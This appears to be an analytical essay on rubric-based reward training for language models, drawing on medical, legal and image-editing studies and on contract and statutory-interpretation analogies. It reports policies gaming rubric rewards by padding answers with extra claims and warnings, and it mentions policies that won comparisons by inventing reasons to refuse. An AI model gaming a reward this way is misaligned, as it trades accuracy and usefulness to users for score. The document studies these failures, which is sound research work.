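| Dimension | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved, and the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The policy also learned to add warnings, such as advice to consult a doctor. Its score on criteria that call for such warnings rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest increase for any type of criterion, but the panel's safety rating fell slightly.

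Even without a rubric, the panel had some criteria. Its instructions defined the first five dimensions in the table and included a warning that a long list with several errors should score lower than a shorter, accurate answer. The comparison is therefore partly between a rubric for each question and a general rubric written with this failure in mind. The correctness scale also counts incorrect claims instead of measuring their share of all claims. An answer with one or two incorrect claims scores 5, and an answer with five or more scores 1, so a long answer can score lower than a short one even if the same share of its claims is correct.

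Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at different stages of training. Answers with higher rubric scores tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.42) and more incorrect claims (0.18), but rubric scores had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were wrong (−0.03). The policy probably made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims, but a patient who acts on a false claim can still be harmed.

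The effect was weaker on HealthBench questions. Of the 718 questions that had a clear winner under both methods, the panel preferred the trained model on 487 when it used the physicians' criteria, but preferred the untrained model on 407 when it judged without them. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effect to HealthBench's more balanced criteria, but the policy had trained on the same RubricHub rubrics in both cases, and the ratings without a rubric don't use HealthBench's criteria. A simpler explanation is that answers to these questions grew in length by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8. Even so, this policy's HealthBench score had risen by almost half during training. Much of the evidence for rubric rewards consists of gains on tests like HealthBench, and here such a gain came with a small loss in overall quality.

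These results come from a single training run in each setting, and language models, not people, compared the answers. Models also wrote the training rubrics. Chen and colleagues cite work in which replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved judges' accuracy by an average of 27%, so better rubrics might have done less damage. Across all four training runs, using a stronger grader reduced the fall in the overall rating from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

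### Why rubrics mostly list what to include

A presence criterion rewards an answer for containing something, and an absence criterion rewards it for avoiding a fault. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort the 12,956 criteria in their 500 medical rubrics. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. During training, the policy's score on the presence criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

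A doctor can write down in a few minutes what an answer about chest pain should contain, but nobody can list everything it shouldn't contain. The answer could recommend any of thousands of unsuitable drugs, misstate any fact, or put a history of cardiology before the urgent advice.

One broad criterion, such as "contains no false statements", would cover many of these faults. It would need a very knowledgeable grader, and even a perfect one wouldn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the criterion is worth 0.8 points and each sentence has a 10% chance of being false. An answer of $n$ sentences earns the points with probability $0.9^n$, so the expected cost of adding one more sentence is

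$$0.8 \times (0.9^n - 0.9^{n+1}) = 0.08 \times 0.9^n$$

The risk of an error in the first sentence lowers the expected reward by 0.08 points, but the same risk in the twenty-first lowers it by less than 0.01, because the answer has probably already lost the 0.8 points to an earlier error. If each extra sentence also has a 2% chance of meeting another criterion worth 0.7 points, it adds 0.014 points on average. From the eighteenth sentence onwards, each added sentence therefore raises the expected reward, even though the grader catches every error.

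Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether the imbalance caused the decline in quality. Testing this would require training policies on the same questions with different shares of absence criteria. The researchers suggest experiments of this kind as a next step.

### Penalties, length limits and overall scores

Subtracting points for every error would keep the penalty for each additional false sentence from shrinking. Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026) tested a reward based on counting errors in *When Rubrics Fail*. Their policy edits photographs to show a person wearing a different garment, a task with many acceptable results but fairly recognisable mistakes, such as the wrong sleeve length. At first the grader listed the errors and a formula turned the list into a reward. This reward was too noisy because the grader listed different errors for nearly identical images. The researchers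 then told the grader to count errors without listing them and to return only a score for each of five aspects of the image.

The table shows the average error score after training, where lower is better. The reference picture showed the garment either laid flat or worn by another person.

| Reward | Garment laid flat | Garment worn by someone |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 6.02 | 5.49 |
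| Rubric for each image | 5.60 | 5.53 |
| One overall score | 5.37 | 5.28 |
| Error counting without lists | 5.31 | 5.20 |

Error counting did best, but asking for one overall score did nearly as well. The test also counted errors, which favours a policy trained to reduce them. The model that wrote the rubrics had no reference image of a correct result, which put the rubrics at a disadvantage. The experiment is stronger evidence against using rubrics for this task than it is in favour of error counting in general.

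Penalties can also make a ranking worse. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics written by legal experts, with points for substance and deductions for faults such as irrelevant material. When GPT-5.4 graded answers with these rubrics, answers of higher intended quality earned more positive points, but the deductions cancelled much of this advantage. Removing the deductions made GPT-5.4's rankings substantially more accurate but made little difference to the accuracy of human lawyers' rankings.

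In training, targeted penalties have worked best after someone has seen the fault, as with Llama 4 Maverick's self-praise and DR Tulu's unwanted Python code. Guessing faults in advance is less reliable. The pitfall criteria in the early version of *Rubrics as Rewards* brought no visible benefit, and rubric writers often miss more basic things. *C2* (2026) reports a blind check of 80 rubrics written by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The check looked for missing key constraints and other faults, and found none in 28 of the rubrics. After the researchers trained the rubric writer, 42 out of 80 had none.

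Limiting length is simpler, and it would probably have helped the medical policy. If the share of false claims stayed the same, an answer cut to its original length would contain about as many errors as before training. But the rubric would still determine which claims were worth keeping, and nobody has tested a limit on this policy. The right length also depends on the task. Mahmoud's panel preferred shorter medical answers, while the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* tended to prefer longer documents.

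A developer could also add an overall quality score to the reward, much as DeepMind combined preference and rule scores for Sparrow. The medical results give a rough idea of how much weight such a score would need. Training raised the rubric score from 29.2% to 42.7%, a gain of 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overall rating fell by 1.02 on a scale from 1 to 7, which is 0.17 after rescaling. If the reward were the rubric score plus $\lambda$ times the rescaled rating, the untrained model would come out ahead only when

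$$\lambda > \frac{0.135}{0.17} \approx 0.8$$

The overall score would therefore need almost as much weight as the rubric to reverse the ranking of these two models. A smaller weight might still improve training, because the policy would learn from both scores throughout. However, policies can learn to exploit an overall score too, just as some learned to win comparisons by inventing reasons to refuse.

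### Contracts have the same gaps

Employers have faced a similar problem for much longer. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a reward to a contract between an employer and a worker. Contracts leave things out because nobody can foresee every situation, drafting more terms costs money, and courts can't enforce terms about facts that nobody can verify. The authors conclude that misspecified rewards are largely unavoidable and usually not accidental.

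Each of these causes also applies to rubrics. Whoever wrote the chest-pain rubric didn't foresee the relative's tablets, every extra criterion adds to the cost of grading, and no grader can check whether a tenant eventually recovered the deposit.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also use a result from economics about jobs with several tasks. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, teachers may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary can then work better than a bonus. By the same reasoning, strongly rewarding completeness can make a policy worse at whatever the rubric doesn't measure.

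The economists' remedy is to weaken the incentive for the measurable part. Halving every weight in a rubric would not do this under GRPO, because the scale of the rewards doesn't affect GRPO's updates. A developer would have to stop training earlier, strengthen the drift penalty, or base more of the reward on something other than the rubric.

The comparison with contracts also suggests that an incomplete rubric can work well enough to be useful, since people keep signing incomplete contracts. The parties often plan to renegotiate, much as developers revise a rubric during training, or they expect a court to fill the gaps. A person hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase even if the contract doesn't mention vases, because law and custom supply the missing term. Nothing supplies that term for a robot rewarded only for moving boxes, so it will knock over a vase in its path.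 Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will also have to draw on norms from outside the reward.

A language model used as a grader has been trained on a lot of text about such norms. It can mark down the answer that recommends a relative's tablets if the developer asks for one overall rating, but not if it can return only a verdict on each of the four criteria. Letting the grader fill the gaps should work best for omissions that almost any reader would notice. For less obvious ones, the result depends on the grader's own judgment, which the author wrote the rubric to restrain.

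Chen and colleagues cite a proof that for any rubric with a fixed, finite set of criteria, there is some possible true reward that the rubric can't predict at all. They take this to mean that fixed rubrics must fail as tasks become more varied, but the proof only shows that such a reward exists. A reward for answers with an even number of words, for example, could be unrelated to all four chest-pain criteria, but nobody wants that reward. The proof is a better argument against using one rubric for every question than against writing a new one for each. Only experiments can show how much of what people actually want a rubric misses.

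### One rule, several readings

Even a rule that covers the right subject can mean different things to different readers. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published constitution and asked five language models whether chatbot answers in about 1,000 real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about indicating a desire solely for humanity's benefit, the share was more than 85%. Counting any single dissent makes the disagreement look larger than a pairwise comparison would.

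Lawyers deal with ambiguous laws by agreeing on how to interpret them or by redrafting them, and the researchers tried both. Telling all five models to use the same method of interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly, generally reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules, though not every method helped with every rule.

For the redrafting test, one model applied each rule under 12 methods of interpretation. The researchers measured disagreement on a scale where 0 means the 12 readings agree and 1 means they split evenly. A rule to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty scored 0.265. After a model reworded it as a rule not to "promote or condone" them, it scored 0.027. The other four rules improved by similar amounts.

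The torture example also shows that rewording a criterion to increase agreement can weaken it. Most conversations have nothing to do with torture. Readers can reasonably disagree about whether a pancake recipe opposes torture, but they will all agree that it doesn't promote it. Much of the revision's gain in consistency probably came from replacing a requirement to actively oppose torture with a ban on promoting it, which almost every answer satisfies. As a criterion under GRPO, the ban would therefore have almost no effect. Most of the seven people who reviewed the change saw no substantial shift in meaning, but a policy trained on the new wording would get less reward for speaking against torture when the subject came up.

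The ambiguity argument is strongest against broad principles like these. A criterion such as "Tells the user to call emergency services now" leaves far less room for interpretation. He and colleagues point out that lawmakers sometimes choose broad language deliberately so that a law can adapt to situations they didn't foresee. The researchers acknowledge that their method makes interpretations more consistent but doesn't ensure that the agreed reading is the one the author intended.

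### Quality that experts recognise but don't list

Experts may also recognise good work without being able to say in advance what makes it good. Yang and colleagues take this idea from education research, including Sadler's 2009 work on grading, and test it in law. They had Claude Opus 4.6 produce work for 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, by asking for excellent, good or intermediate levels of qualities such as depth, precision and nuance. On some tasks, 51 practising lawyers scored each document with an expert-written rubric, and on others they chose the better of two documents.

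| Method | Correlation with the intended ranking | Higher-quality document wins | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two documents | 0.908 | 66.9% | 1.9 minutes |
| Scoring with a rubric | 0.150 | 54.2% | 4.7 minutes |

The correlations make the difference look larger than it is for any single judgement. The researchers pooled many lawyers' judgements on each task before calculating the correlations, and with only three quality levels, pooling can turn a modest tendency into an almost perfect ranking. In the second column, which compares single judgements, the gap is about 13 percentage points.

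Length explains much of this gap. The higher-quality documents were usually longer, so the researchers reversed which document was longer in 300 pairs and had returning lawyers judge them. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. The lawyers had originally beaten chance (50%) by 16.9 points, so removing that share leaves 5.7 points, or a success rate of about 56%, close to the 54.2% for rubrics. Unspoken expertise would then explain much less of the gap. This adjustment may go too far, since careful legal analysis takes more words, and length may have helped the rubric scores as well.

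The most senior lawyers gained the least from choosing freely, which is further evidence that the gap didn't come from expertise lawyers can't put into words. If it had, they should have gained the most. The gap may instead arise because choosing between two documents is easier than scoring one. The rubrics may also have measured something different from what the researchers varied, since about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties.

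Other legal evidence is mixed. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a Polish study in which a grader gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The exam committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors, although the grader had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. A mandatory criterion could prevent some results like this if its author knew which errors were fundamental. The review also reports that on US exams, a grader comparing answers with the help of a rubric did no better than one scoring them separately.

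Meta's work on expert writing suggests that some unspoken standards can also become criteria after experts have shown what they prefer. Chen and colleagues note that in *ResearchRubrics*, a benchmark for research reports, 39.4% of the criteria cover things that users expect but never ask for. People wrote all of these criteria, so a standard that users leave unstated may still be possible to write down. The hardest qualities to capture are those nobody notices until a new answer has or lacks them.

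### Who decides what counts as good?

The deposit rubric gives its largest weight, three points, to telling the user to demand the money in writing. A tenants' group would probably approve, but a landlords' association might give those points to "Tells the user to check whether the landlord can deduct the cost of damage." Both criteria are short and easy to check, but each favors one side, and a grader could apply either one perfectly without revealing that.

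Shan and Shao warn that a rubric can build in cultural, political or institutional biases that people then treat as objective standards. Even when every criterion is public, it can be hard to tell whose values the weights favor. In HealthBench, for example, criteria that call for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a professional, carry 18.6% of the weight. That reflects a sensible medical habit, but a patient who can't afford a doctor might prefer more weight on advice about what to do at home.

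The correct reading of some criteria depends on the language. Shan and Shao give the example of "respectfulness", which in Japanese and Korean depends on honorific forms that vary with the relationship between the speakers. They propose keeping shared criteria, such as factual accuracy, separate from criteria that need a local version.

Writing the standard down at least lets people argue about it. A paper by He and colleagues describes Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, in which about 1,000 US adults submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes on how an AI system should behave. One proposal was that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another was that developers shouldn't train it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The project kept statements that reached a threshold of agreement within the different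 opinion groups, and the developers reworded them for training.

He and colleagues object that such projects lack the safeguards of real lawmaking, such as judicial review and a public record of why each rule exists. Without that record, graders and critics cannot look up what a vague principle was meant to achieve. A vote by 1,000 Americans also has little authority over users elsewhere. Coyne argues that labellers can have authority only if they represent the population and the developer agrees to accept their decision. It seems reasonable to ask the same of people who write criteria for the public.

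### Preference reward models have the same gaps

A reward model can be trained on people's choices without a list of criteria, but people still have to decide what matters. Labellers also overlook things, as when they favoured answers that gave a US hotline number without thinking of users abroad. They often prefer longer answers, and their choices reflect the values of the particular people the developer hired. The reward model combines all these influences into a single score.

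The evidence doesn't support Chen and colleagues' general claim that rubrics are structurally superior to reward models. A reward model can learn to favour a quality that nobody thought to write down, such as conciseness, if labellers care about it. In the medical experiment, the rubrics rewarded a decline that showed up in a general judgement of quality. But a reward model can learn an unwritten bias just as easily, and its developer may not find out until the policy has exaggerated it.

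Rubrics have a clearer advantage when something goes wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues could see from the criteria that nine-tenths of the weight went to including things, and a developer could check this before training starts. With a reward model, a developer can only test examples and infer what it rewards.

Researchers don't yet know whether training on rubric scores or on choices produces a better policy in fields like law. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* supplied 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices on the same 30 tasks, so researchers could fit one reward model to the scores and another to the choices. Yang and colleagues published the data for such comparisons but did not train any models on it.
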